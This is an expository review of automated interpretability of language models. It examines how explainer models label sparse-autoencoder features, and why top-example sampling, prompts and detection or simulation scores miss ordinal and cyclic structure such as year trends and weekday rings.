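# Whether language-model explainers can detect order and cycles in feature activations

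## Features, their activations and the models that describe them

Automated interpretation uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what happens inside another. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, which is its internal state at that point. Researchers break this state into simpler components called features, collect passages that activate a given feature, and pass them to a second model, the explainer. The explainer writes a short description, such as "references to cold weather", which becomes the feature's label.

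Labels like that name a category, which is enough to describe many features. Other features respond by degree. Their activation may rise with the temperature given in the text, or peak at every tenth year. Nobody seems to have directly measured how often explainers notice such patterns, so any answer has to rely on related work about the patterns and about how explainers use the evidence they get.

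### Features and activations

A feature is a direction or a single unit inside a network that researchers treat as one variable. For each token it has one value, its activation, which measures how strongly the feature fires there. Early work took individual neurons as the units. Many neurons fire in quite unrelated contexts, which makes any single description of them poor, and most researchers now use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. This is a small extra network that learns to rewrite the internal state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. In slightly simplified notation, their SAE computes

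$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

Here *x* is the internal state for one token, *d<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of feature *i*, and *f<sub>i</sub>(x)* is its activation. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *b*, *d*, *w* and *c* to reduce both the gap between *x* and its reconstruction and a penalty on the total activation. The penalty pushes most activations to zero. The largest dictionary held about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

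An activation therefore shows whether a feature is on and how strongly. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) built an SAE that handles the two separately, using a threshold for each feature that sets lower values to zero and leaves higher values unchanged. A category label describes when a feature is on, so it doesn't capture a steady rise with temperature, which shows only in the strength of the activation.

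How strongly a feature activates may be worth describing. One feature that Templeton and colleagues examined activates most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. They suggested several explanations for the weaker activations. Strength may represent the model's confidence that the concept is present, or the feature may respond fully to central examples and partly to related ones. The SAE may also have separated its features poorly, or feature directions that are not quite at right angles may interfere with each other. They expected very weak activations to mean little, and noted that the largest ones affect the model's behaviour most.

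That is a fair reason to label a feature from its strongest examples, though it covers the middle of the range less well than the bottom. It also suggests a check. Noise has no reason to line up with temperature or date, so if a feature's weaker activations fall in order along some variable, the degree is probably part of what the feature represents. (Interference from a neighbouring feature could still produce a gentle slope, which is why this is evidence and not proof.)

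### From passages to a label

The explain-and-score method dates from May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write and score explanations for the neurons of GPT-2 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. OpenAI's post of the same title reported that there were 307,200 neurons, that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, and that some neurons may behave in ways too complex for a short description. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI released Delphi, an open-source pipeline for SAE features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* and reduced the estimated cost of a million labels to $200.

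Paulo and colleagues illustrate the process with a feature that responds to the idea of going back. They first run the model and its SAE over ten million tokens of text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and record where each feature fires. This feature fires on passages containing "will return to", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and on one about the term "regression". In the standard set-up, the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, then receives 40 such passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed after each passage, and instructions to describe concisely what the examples have in common. For the going-back feature it produced the label "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", adding that these often indicate a return or a reversal. A judge model then receives the label and a mix of passages, and predicts which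 of them activate the feature. The detection score measures how well it distinguishes the passages that activate the feature from those that don't.

The label is a decent summary of what the passages share. But it doesn't show whether "retreat" activates the feature as strongly as "return" does, even though the explainer could have worked that out from the numbers in the prompt.

Practice in 2026 still looks much like this. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls the short label written from top-activating examples (the passages on which a feature fires most strongly) the workhorse of the field. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes a tool for browsing 36,864 features, each labeled by GPT5-mini from the feature's 16 strongest contexts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, compared labels from three explainers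 for 16,384 features of the open model Gemma-2-9b. One explainer received passages from four bands of activation strength, and the other two sets of labels already existed on Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts feature data. By contrast, *SAEExplainer* (2026) presents a model that turns a feature's direction into a description without reading passages first, and *SAGE* (2025) replaces the single pass with repeated rounds of forming and testing hypotheses.

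These methods differ in procedure more than in aim. *SAGE*, for all its extra testing, defines a good explanation as one that accurately describes the set of input patterns that make a feature activate. Paulo and colleagues hold that a label should work as a binary classifier, separating passages that activate the feature from passages that do not. A set has members and non-members, and a binary classifier has two answers, so a label can meet either standard perfectly and leave out every difference of degree. The checks that people run on labels share the gap. Kim and colleagues sort features into five diagnostic categories:

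- well-explained
- missed syntax
- missed context
- noisy activation
- incoherent splitting, where two features divide one concept at no clear boundary

None of the five is about the shape of the feature's response. A feature whose activation rises with temperature would presumably count as well explained by the label "temperatures", because the label captures what its examples have in common.

### Tuning curves

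To talk about the shape of a response one needs something to plot it against. Neuroscientists use tuning curves, which show how a neuron's firing varies with a quantity such as the angle of a line in view, and interpretability researchers have taken over the idea. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, define the tuning curve of feature *j* as its mean activation at each value *v* of an ordered variable:

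$$\tau_j(v) = \frac{1}{|S_v|}\sum_{t \in S_v} f_j(x_t)$$

where *S<sub>v</sub>* is the set of tokens with the value *v*. One of their variables is bracket depth, the number of brackets still open at a given point in the text, from 0 to 10. In Gemma-2-2B they found a feature that rises steadily with depth, another that fires sharply at depth 0 and hardly elsewhere, and others that peak at particular depths. Repeating peaks turn up in a different variable. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, plotted the features of several SAEs on Llama3.1-8B against the year mentioned in the text, and found some that follow the last digit and so fire every ten years, alongside others that carry the decade.

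| Shape of the curve | Example | A label that would report it |
|---|---|---|
| Flat across the category | An imagined feature that fires equally on every month | "Names of months" |
| Steady rise | A bracket feature in Bassi and Tomar | "Brackets, more strongly the deeper the nesting" |
| Single peak | A bracket feature that peaks at one depth, also in Bassi and Tomar | "Brackets, strongest at one depth and weaker on either side" |
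| Repeating peaks | A year feature in Bhalla and colleagues | "Years, with a peak every ten years at the same last digit" |

Ordinal structure means that activation depends on position along an ordering, for example by rising steadily or having a single peak. Cyclic structure means that activation depends on position around a loop, or repeats at a fixed interval along a line. These two forms of cyclic structure are closely related. The last digit of the year, for example, repeats every ten years, so a feature that depends only on that digit responds the same way to the years *v*, *v* + 10, *v* + 20 and so on.

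A feature with a single peak is ordinal only if its activation declines gradually around the peak. If a feature fires only at depth 0, "outermost level, no open brackets" describes it completely, and the ordering adds nothing. A feature that is strongest at 1975, weaker at 1970 and 1980, and weaker again at 1965 and 1985 has more similar activations for nearby years than for distant ones. A label like "the 1970s" replaces that gradual decline with an arbitrary cutoff.

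### Structure in one feature and structure across several

A tuning curve describes one feature, but order and cycles can also lie in how several features are arranged, even when each has a correct label. The days of the week are the standard example. In Llama3.1-8B, the internal states for the seven days form a ring, and Bhalla and colleagues found SAE features that each favour a single day. An explainer that labels these features "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on is correct. But if each feature fires only on its own day, none of the seven tuning curves shows the ring, because the ring depends on which days' states are next to each other.

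Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of coverage tiling. The internal states for one concept lie along a low-dimensional curve or surface, called a manifold, and several features each cover part of it. In their account, only the whole group of features carries the geometric meaning, so someone who inspects the features one at a time will miss that meaning or, worse, infer a false one.

When the structure is in one feature's curve, the explainer needs examples from more of that curve. These could be passages from the whole range of activation strengths or, better, a sweep, a set of inputs that differ only in the ordered variable. To detect a ring of seven weekday features, the explainer needs to be given the features together, because more passages about Tuesday will not reveal the ring, however well chosen they are. Someone must first find out which features belong together, which is hard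 in a dictionary of thousands or millions. Some concepts, such as years, need both remedies. Each year feature has a smooth curve that overlaps with others, and the features cover the whole range only together.

Accurate labels can still fail to distinguish features from one another. McCann reanalysed 722 features that human experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 distinct labels. Of these features, 82.1% shared their label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". Detection scoring misses this problem because it tests each label against its own feature without checking whether the label fits neighbouring features equally well. The labels averaged about three words and mostly concerned grammar. McCann expects machine-written labels to be worse but has not measured them. If a family of bracket features all received the label "brackets in code", the labels would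 be accurate but would omit the nesting depth that distinguishes the features.

### What a label would have to contain

The question is which inputs an explainer needs before it will write "rises with temperature" or "repeats every ten years". A reasonable test of success is whether someone who has only the label could sketch the feature's tuning curve or, for a group of features, put them in order. The label doesn't have to include the word "periodic". "Years ending in 7" passes because anyone can work out the ten-year interval from it, while "Years" is too general to pass.

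Giving an explainer passages from a feature's whole activation range helps only if the explainer also writes down the trend. In an invented example, a feature's activation is 1 when the text mentions 0 °C, 3 at 10 °C, 5 at 20 °C, 7 at 30 °C and 9 at 40 °C. An explainer that receives only the strongest passages will see only heatwaves and write "very hot weather". A reader of that label would expect no activation at 10 °C, where the activation is a third of its maximum. An explainer that receives passages from the whole range may write "temperatures in degrees", which is true of every passage. The reader's best guess is then 5 everywhere, which is 4 too high at 0 °C and 4 too low at 40 °C. Adding "more strongly the hotter it is" to the label would remove most of this error.

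An explanation that misses order can lead to wrong predictions, and it can also give a wrong idea of what information the model has. A model with only a detector for hot weather can register that it is hot, whereas a graded temperature feature would let it compare two temperatures. A tuning curve alone cannot show whether a given model uses such a feature. Bassi and Tomar are careful on this point. They swapped the part of the internal state that carries the ordinal value and found that a simple classifier could no longer read the value properly, but they did not test whether the model's own output changed. Bhalla and colleagues did test the output. They moved the internal state in small steps from the average position for Wednesday to the average position for Thursday, and the model's output probabilities shifted smoothly along the way, which the labels "Wednesday" and "Thursday" alone would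 have given no reason to expect.

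## The standard pipeline: what its examples, prompts and scores leave out

An explainer can describe a trend only if it is visible in the passages the explainer receives. Even then, it may leave the trend out because it was instructed to look for something else, and the score may not reflect the omission. How much the explanation misses depends on the shape of the feature's tuning curve, as a small invented example shows.

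### Top examples keep some curves and lose others

Suppose a corpus has one passage about each year from 1900 to 1999, and three features respond to the year on a scale from 0 to 10:

- The rising feature climbs in equal steps from 0 at 1900 to 10 at 1999.
- The peaked feature reaches 10 at 1950 and loses 0.2 for every year of distance, so it is still at 5 in 1925 and 1975.
- The ten-year feature reaches 10 at every year ending in 5 and follows a cosine wave down to 0 at every year ending in 0.

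The explainer receives the ten strongest passages for each feature.

For the rising feature, these are the passages about 1990 to 1999. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) describes a common prompt format that rescales activations to a fixed range such as 0 to 10. Rounded to whole numbers, the activations for 1990 to 1994 are all 9 and those for 1995 to 1999 are all 10. The natural label is "the 1990s", and the step from 9 to 10 is the only sign of a rise that began ninety years earlier. Decimals would help in principle. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) gave its explainer decimal activations, which in the toy corpus would run 9.1, 9.2, 9.3 and so on in date order. In real text, the surrounding words also change a feature's activation, probably by enough to hide steps of 0.1.

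An explainer can do better with the peaked feature. Its top examples all lie between 1945 and 1955, so the explainer can locate the peak correctly by writing "years around 1950". The examples don't show how wide the peak is, because it is broad enough that all ten activations round to 9 or 10. If the peak were narrower, with activation falling a full point for each year away from 1950, the same ten examples would range from 10 down to 5 and show the decline.

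For the ten-year feature, the strongest passages are exactly those for 1905, 1915, 1925 and so on up to 1995. They span the century and share only their last digit, so the explainer could find the pattern "years ending in 5". That explanation would still omit the gradual decline in activation on either side (to about 9 at years ending in 4 or 6, and 6.5 at years ending in 3 or 7), but a reader could work out the ten-year interval from it.

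There is some evidence that last digits do stand out in this kind of material. He et al. replaced the attention layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which move information between tokens, with thousands of sparse units that each have one activation per token. They then interpreted six units that take part in addition. Based on the tokens that contributed to each unit's activation in ordinary text, they described one as "ending with 4 or 6" and another as "ending with 7, sometimes 6". Plots over a full grid of number pairs showed last digits 4 to 6 for the first unit and 6 to 8 for the second, so the descriptions from text had the right period but slightly wrong digit ranges. However, the researchers already knew that the units did arithmetic, and an explainer model without that hint may never compare last digits.

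The toy corpus is also more even than real text, which has many passages about the same year and far more about some years than others. If ten passages mention 1999, all ten examples for the rising feature could mention 1999, and the label would then describe a single year instead of a decade. The ten-year feature is less vulnerable to this because its peaks are equally high. If mentions double from each decade to the next, so that half of the strongest passages are about 1995, the chance that ten of those passages picked at random are all about 1995 is roughly one in a thousand. Only a very uneven corpus would hide the pattern. If nine in ten of the strongest passages were about 1995, the chance would be 35%.

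### Sampling from the whole range

The usual remedy is quantile sampling, which sorts a feature's activating passages by strength, divides the list into bands and takes some passages from each. Methods differ in how fully they adopt this and in how they show activation strength to the explainer. The table includes MaxAct\*, an earlier method that Golimblevskaia and colleagues used as a baseline for their own method, CircuitLens.

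| Method | Passages per feature | Where they come from | How the explainer sees strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 8 | The strongest | A decimal beside each token |
| MaxAct\* | 15 | A random draw from the strongest 1,000 | More angle brackets around stronger tokens |
| Kim and colleagues, Llama explainer | 20 | Four bands, five from each | Format adapted from Delphi |
| Delphi, from Paulo and colleagues | 40 | Bands across the whole range | Numbers listed after each passage |
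| CircuitLens | 100 | Twenty bands | Only the most active token marked |

Sampling passages from every activation band works well for the rising feature. Four passages from each of ten bands would give the explainer four years from every decade, with activations that climb from near 0 to 10. Five passages from each of four bands would give it five years from every quarter-century, which is also enough to show the climb. The peaked feature is harder because its weakest band contains years from both ends of the century, so the explainer has to notice that activations are weak for both 1905 and 1995 but strong for 1950.

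Wider sampling makes the ten-year feature harder to explain. Only a ninth of the years that activate it at all end in 5, so a sample of twenty passages from four bands would contain about two of them. The strongest band would mix years ending in 4, 5 and 6, and the full sample would contain almost every last digit. The activation values beside the tokens still contain the pattern, but an explainer would have to sort the twenty years by last digit to see it. Otherwise the obvious label is "years". Top examples therefore work better for the ten-year feature, but they hide the rise, which banded examples show. A prompt could include both sets, clearly separated.

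Another problem is that the bands ensure variety in activation strength, but a tuning curve needs examples from a wide range of years. If mentions double each decade, years before 1950 make up 3% of all mentions, and a banded sample of forty passages would contain about one from that period. The explainer would see a rise from the 1960s onwards and would have to guess the rest of the curve.

The corpus sometimes contains too few activations of a feature to sample from. Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens through an SAE with 131,000 features and found that, on average, 30% of the features in a layer fired no more than 200 times. Spread evenly over the years of a century, 200 activations come to two per year. Passages can also be too short. Delphi's are 32 tokens long, and its developers expect it to do poorly on features that depend on longer contexts, which could include bracket depth.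 If eight brackets are open and five of them opened before the passage starts, the passage contains only three, so the explainer cannot work out that the depth is eight, however many passages it receives.

Published comparisons show that sampling changes what labels cover, but they do not show that it helps labels describe order. Paulo and colleagues compared the two approaches on a test set of more than 500 features. The median detection score was 0.72 with top examples and 0.74 with banded ones. The difference was much larger for two individual features. For one, top examples led to a label about buffers (things that separate or protect) that scored 0.74. Examples from the whole range led to a broader label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and it scored 0.93. For a feature about food, the label from top examples scored 0.89, while the wider sample produced a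 vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

The buffer case is more informative about order. When the explainer received weaker examples, it widened the category and joined the parts with "or". The longer label doesn't show which part activates the feature most, so a reader still couldn't sketch the curve.

CircuitLens samples more widely than the others. Activations pile up near zero, so Golimblevskaia and colleagues give passages in crowded bands a lower weight. With *n<sub>b</sub>* activations in band *b*, each has a weight of

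$$w = \frac{1}{n_b^{0.9}}$$

and the band as a whole has a weight of *n<sub>b</sub>*<sup>0.1</sup>. A band with a thousand times as many activations as another therefore contributes only about twice as many passages. They concluded that sampling the full distribution gives a more faithful picture of a feature's general behaviour. Their highest scores, though, came from top examples in a corpus about a hundred times larger. Corpus size and sampling method changed together in that comparison, so it cannot settle which kind of sampling is better.

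### Prompts that ask what the examples share

After that wide sampling, CircuitLens removes most of the information about activation strength. It cuts each passage down to the tokens that caused the activation and marks the most active one, but leaves out the numbers. It also groups passages by the internal components behind the activation, has the explainer describe each group separately, and then merges the descriptions. Grouping helps with features that respond to several unrelated things. For the rising feature, the loss of the numbers would outweigh that benefit, because the explainer would see "1920" and "1990" with no indication that one activates the feature far more than the other.

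Other prompts include the activation values but draw attention away from them by asking what the examples have in common. He et al. told GPT-4o that higher values mean a stronger connection between token and feature, then asked it to infer the "common characteristic that these tokens collectively suggest" and summarise it in a single sentence. The Delphi instructions are similar: "Simply describe the text features that are common in the examples". Passages about 1920 and 1990 both mention a year, so an explainer could report that as the common feature. A trend is a difference between examples, so an explainer that follows these instructions closely may omit it.

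The Delphi prompt itself contains an example of this omission. One of its worked examples uses idioms such as "over the moon", and one version spells out the reasoning step by step. The sample answer in that version includes the observation that activation is highest for the more common idioms, but its final description is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". This turns a difference in activation strength into a requirement that the idiom be common, so a reader would expect rare idioms not to activate the feature at all. Paulo and colleagues omitted the step-by-step reasoning from their main experiments because it cost more and barely changed the scores.

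Removing the activation numbers from the explainer's prompt lowered the median detection score only from 0.74 to 0.73. Explainers may make almost no use of the numbers, or they may use them in ways that detection scores can't measure. The same doubt applies to the number of examples. The score rose from 0.71 with ten examples to 0.74 with forty, then levelled off at 0.73 with sixty, but forty examples may be plenty for naming a category and still too few for tracing a curve in the activations. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what the scores can measure.

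### What the scores can register

In detection scoring, the judge model gives only a yes or a no for each passage. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating passages per feature, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. In fuzzing, the judge sees each passage with some tokens marked and decides, again yes or no, whether the marks are in the right place. Both scores count a passage about 1901 and a passage about 1999 as equally positive, although the rising feature barely responds to the first and responds fully to the second.

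Simulation scoring does use activation strength. A model reads the label and predicts an activation for every token, often as a whole number from 0 to 10, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. This score could therefore penalize labels that leave out order. The calculation below derives the size of that penalty from the score's definition. It is original arithmetic, not a published result.

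Suppose a feature fires only on tokens in one category, which make up a share *p* of all tokens. Within the category its activation has mean *m* and mean square *s*. A label that names only the category leads to a prediction of 1 inside it and 0 outside. (Any other constant would give the same correlation.) The covariance between prediction and activation is *pm*(1 − *p*). The variance of the prediction is *p*(1 − *p*), and the variance of the activation is *ps* − *p*²*m*². Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives

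$$r = \frac{m\sqrt{1-p}}{\sqrt{s - p\,m^2}}$$

For a rare category, *p* is close to zero and *r* is close to *m*/√*s*. A steady rise from 0 to 1 has *m* = 1/2 and *s* = 1/3, so *r* is about 0.87. A cosine wave between 0 and 1 has *m* = 1/2 and *s* = 3/8, so *r* is about 0.82. A label that omits the curve's shape entirely can therefore still score above 0.8.

However, if the score covers only tokens within the category, the label "years" leads to the same prediction for every token. A constant prediction has no correlation with the feature's activations, so the label scores zero.

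The next table applies this to the invented features under four assumptions: years are rare in the corpus, the non-activating passages mention no years, the judge takes each label literally, and the simulating model exactly draws any curve that a label describes.

| Feature | Label | Detection accuracy | Correlation, all tokens | Correlation, years only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | "Years" | 1.00 | 0.87 | None |
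| Rising | "The 1990s" | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Rising | "Years, more strongly the later they are" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ten-year | "Years" | 1.00 | 0.82 | None |
| Ten-year | "Years ending in 5" | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Ten-year | "Years, strongest at those ending in 5, fading to nothing at 0" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fourth and fifth rows matter most. Unlike "Years", the label "Years ending in 5" includes the ten-year interval, but "Years" does better on both commonly used scores. This is because the feature also fires, more weakly, on years ending in 4, 6 and most other digits, and a judge that reads "Years ending in 5" literally counts each of those as a miss. Choosing between the two labels by these scores would therefore lose the information about the cycle. Only the correlation within years ranks "Years ending in 5" above "Years".

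For the rising feature, detection scores "years" higher than "the 1990s", which is a real benefit. But it scores the full description no higher than "years".

Even the modest penalty in the simulation score mostly disappears in practice. He and colleagues scored each label on four of the strongest passages and four random ones. For the rising feature, the strong passages all have activations between 9 and 10, and the random ones will rarely mention a year. The label "years" would therefore score more than 0.99. If the random passages came from those that activate the feature, it would still score about 0.92.

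Paulo and colleagues argue that labels can be treated as yes-or-no classifiers because SAE features are so sparse that predicting the average activation whenever a feature is on, and zero otherwise, could capture most of the variance. This holds for the toy features, where the squared correlation shows that the prediction captures three quarters of the variance for the rise and two thirds for the cosine wave. The remaining variance is exactly the order in the first case and the cycle in the second. The prediction captures less when a feature has many weak activations and few strong ones. If activations within the category follow an exponential distribution, it captures only half of the variance.

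Typical simulation scores are far below these ceilings. In a test on 100 features, Paulo and colleagues found a median of 0.29 for labels from Llama 3.1 70B, 0.30 for labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.36 for labels that people wrote. With scores this low, most of the shortfall must have other causes, such as predicting activation on the wrong tokens, and the effect of a missing trend would be hard to identify. The human labels did no better than the models' labels on detection and fuzzing, and scored higher only on simulation, which takes activation strength into account. People may have conveyed more about how strongly the features activate, or they may just have been clearer about which tokens matter.

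Simulation is also expensive. With Llama as the judge, scoring 100,000 features costs an estimated $3,600 by the cheaper form of simulation, compared with $588 by detection. Yet simulation seems to add little information about how strongly a feature activates, since its scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores across 800 labels. Paulo and colleagues attribute this correlation to sparsity, which makes simulation mostly a matter of finding the tokens where the feature activates at all.

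Golimblevskaia and colleagues used a framework called FADE, in which a model rates how strongly each passage relates to the label on a scale from 0 to 2. One of FADE's measures checks whether the feature activates more strongly on related passages than on random ones. In principle, if the label mentioned the trend, the model could give a passage about 1990 a 2 and a passage about 1930 a 1. But the feature is almost always inactive on random passages, so the label "years" would score very well without mentioning the trend.

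### Human checks in DECODE

A person looking at the evidence might notice that an explanation omits a trend, even if automatic scores cannot detect the omission. Kim and colleagues built DECODE to bring people back into the process, and the evidence it displays is reasonably good for this purpose. Reviewers see passages from all four bands of activation strength, with more active tokens shaded darker. They first look for pairs of features that split one concept arbitrarily, then decide whether each remaining feature's labels are adequate, and finally assign a cause to each failure. A classifier trained on their decisions makes the remaining ones.

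Three researchers with experience in interpretability each spent about two hours on the 16,384 features and assigned between 138 and 168 labels by hand. After the classifier finished, 45 to 51% of the features counted as well explained. Most of the failures were labeled noisy activation, meaning that the examples had no coherent pattern.

Those percentages are rough. To check them, one of DECODE's developers worked with Claude Opus 4.8 to build a reference set of 233 features. Agreement with this set was measured from 0 to 1, with all five categories weighted equally. The individual experts scored between 0.37 and 0.41, and the three combined scored 0.62. Fixed score thresholds, applied without human involvement, scored 0.36. Decisions made by hand scored much higher (0.60 to 0.65) than those the classifier filled in (0.23 to 0.29).

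For order and cycles, the choice of categories matters more than the accuracy. None of the five categories covers graded activation, so a reviewer who noticed the shading deepen with the year would have nowhere to record it. The share of well-explained features therefore doesn't show how many labels omit a trend.

The consensus score could even penalize a label that mentions a trend. The system splits each explainer's label into phrases, groups similar phrases, and gives no credit to a phrase that only one explainer produced. Suppose all three explainers write "years", and the one with the banded examples also notices the trend and adds "stronger for later years". If the system treats the addition as a separate phrase, the consensus score falls from 1 to 0.83.

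The other risk comes from the search for arbitrary splits, in which reviewers compare features with similar directions and look for a clear conceptual boundary between them. In one pair, one feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and the other fired only on "state". An expert reasonably called that boundary arbitrary. But features that tile a manifold may also have similar directions and no sharp boundary, because their curves overlap. A reviewer could easily mistake two neighbouring year features for an arbitrary split, which would exclude them from the later stages. Kim and colleagues do not report such a case, so this risk is inferred from the definitions.

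One of the experts asked for a way to type in new text and see whether the feature fired, which the interface did not offer. Such tests would settle questions that a fixed set of examples could not. For the rising feature, running a short sentence once for each year from 1900 to 1999 would produce the whole curve.

### When a category is enough

Most users arguably never need the curve. Someone searching a dictionary of 16,000 features for anything to do with toxicity wants to know what each feature is about, and a short category label tells them that better than a paragraph on response shapes. Paulo and colleagues believe that shorter descriptions are generally more useful. They also point out that the passages that activate a given feature are a tiny fraction of all text, so most of the task is telling them apart from other text.

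This is a good reason to make the category the default label, but a weaker one to accept scores that cannot distinguish a complete label from one that omits a trend, because a user who needs the trend has no way of knowing that it is missing. Adding the trend takes a few words, and the correlation within the category would show which features need it.

The difference matters in practice when someone uses the activation as a measurement. Suppose an engineer sees that the rising feature is labeled "years" and sets an alert for any activation above 5 to catch passages that mention a date. The alert would miss every year before 1950. The engineer could not have known this from the label's detection score of 1.00, because detection counts a passage about 1910 as activating the feature, however weakly.

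## Weekdays: correct labels for single days and a ring across features

A fuller label would have helped the engineer with the year feature, because the missing trend belonged to that one feature. The ring of weekdays is a harder case because it is an arrangement of several features, each already labelled correctly. Researchers found the ring by plotting many features together. They disagree about whether it is a continuous cycle, with meaningful positions between Monday and Tuesday, or seven separate states in calendar order.

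### How people found the rings

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) predicted that an SAE with room for more than two features would spread many of them around a circle and use a few at a time. Locating a point on a circle takes two coordinates, so an SAE with only two features for the circle would have to use both on almost every token, which the sparsity penalty discourages. A ten-feature SAE trained on an artificial circle behaved as predicted.

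Features that surround one circle lie in the same plane, and neighbouring ones point in similar directions. The search for real circles relied on this and had three steps:

1. Measure the cosine similarity between feature directions (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) and group similar features into clusters.
2. Run text through the SAE and rebuild each internal state from one cluster *C* alone, skipping tokens on which none of its features fires.
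3. Plot the rebuilt states along their principal components, the perpendicular directions in which they vary most.

In the notation of the SAE formula given earlier, the second step computes

$$\hat{x}_C = \sum_{i \in C} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

For GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues grouped about 25,000 features from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected plots of about 500. In three of these clusters, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century formed rings in the right order. For Mistral 7B, they grouped 65,536 features into about 2,700 clusters, inspected about 2,000, and found the days and months again but nothing else as clear. The rings usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity, which set the radius, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

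People recognised these rings by eye, and no explainer named them. The plots made this easier by colouring each point according to its token, so anyone who knows the calendar could quickly check the order. An unfamiliar ordering would be much easier to overlook. Engels and colleagues say they don't know whether such structures are rare or whether their method misses most of them.

### A score for features that need two dimensions

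They also devised a test for whether a cluster needs more than one dimension. A two-dimensional feature is reducible if some rotation of its axes splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or never active together, like two dog breeds. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible.

Real data rarely meets such definitions exactly, so the test uses two numbers. The separability index *S* is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates *a* and *b* over all rotations *θ*. (Mutual information measures how much one coordinate reveals about the other.) The mixture index *M* is the largest share of points *f* that fit inside a narrow strip, for any direction *v* and offset *c*:

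$$S = \min_{\theta} I(a_\theta; b_\theta), \qquad M_\epsilon = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\!\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{E[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

A high *S* and a low *M* suggest an irreducible feature. When Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by *S*(1 − *M*), the cluster for days ranked 9th, the one for years 15th and the one for months 28th. An automated pipeline could therefore use this score to shortlist clusters.

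The score could not be used to identify a cycle, though, because both indices depend only on where the points lie, not on which day each one represents. If the model had placed Monday between Thursday and Saturday but the ring had kept its shape, the score would have been the same. Clusters for the word "such" and the letter "B" also ranked near the top.

The mixture index also does not separate seven points from a continuous circle. With *ε* at 0.1, the value used in the ranking, seven tight, evenly spaced groups give an *M* of 2/7, or 0.29, because a strip can hold two of them. A perfect continuous circle gives about 0.22. Ordinary scatter in the data could easily hide that difference. Both values are original calculations from the definition.

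### What seven correct labels leave open

Seven correct day labels do not determine the order of the days. Seven days can be arranged around a ring in 360 ways, counting rotations and mirror images as the same, and the same labels would be correct for every arrangement, including an alphabetical one. A reader will assume calendar order and here would be correct, but only from knowing the calendar.

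The order is a relation between features, so an explainer needs evidence of how they relate, such as a table of their similarities. If the seven directions form a perfectly regular flat ring once their average is subtracted, adjacent days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, days two apart have −0.22, and days three apart have −0.90. An explainer given the seven labels and the 21 pairwise similarities could link each day to its two closest neighbours and recover the week without a plot. Engels and colleagues did not try this, and it would still require first finding the right seven features, either by their directions or by how often they fire together.

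Real rings are less regular. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, replotted the Mistral days and months in three dimensions and found that both rings bend up and down in the third dimension, which the flat plots didn't show. Someone who sees only the flat plot will describe a circle and get the order right, but may misjudge which days the model represents most similarly.

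Single labels could contain the ring if each feature also fired weakly on the neighbouring days. The Monday feature's tuning curve would then include Sunday and Tuesday, and its label could be "Monday, and weakly Sunday and Tuesday". A reader could rebuild the whole order from seven such labels. The explainer would need examples of the weak activations, and it would have to report them as weaker instead of widening the category to "days around the start of the week".

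### What changing the position on the ring does

A ring in a plot might have no effect on what the model does, so Engels and colleagues tested for an effect with questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They combined seven days with seven intervals to make 49 weekday prompts, and twelve months with twelve intervals to make 144 month prompts.

| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
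|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the rings but does no better than guessing, so finding a ring in a model doesn't show that the model can use it.

For the two larger models, the researchers trained a linear probe that maps the internal state at the day's token to a point on a circle. They then replaced the original day's point with another day's and set the rest of the state to its average over all prompts, so that only the position on the circle identified the day. They did this 294 times for weekdays and 1,584 times for months. In early layers, changing only the position on the circle shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state with one from a prompt about the other day.

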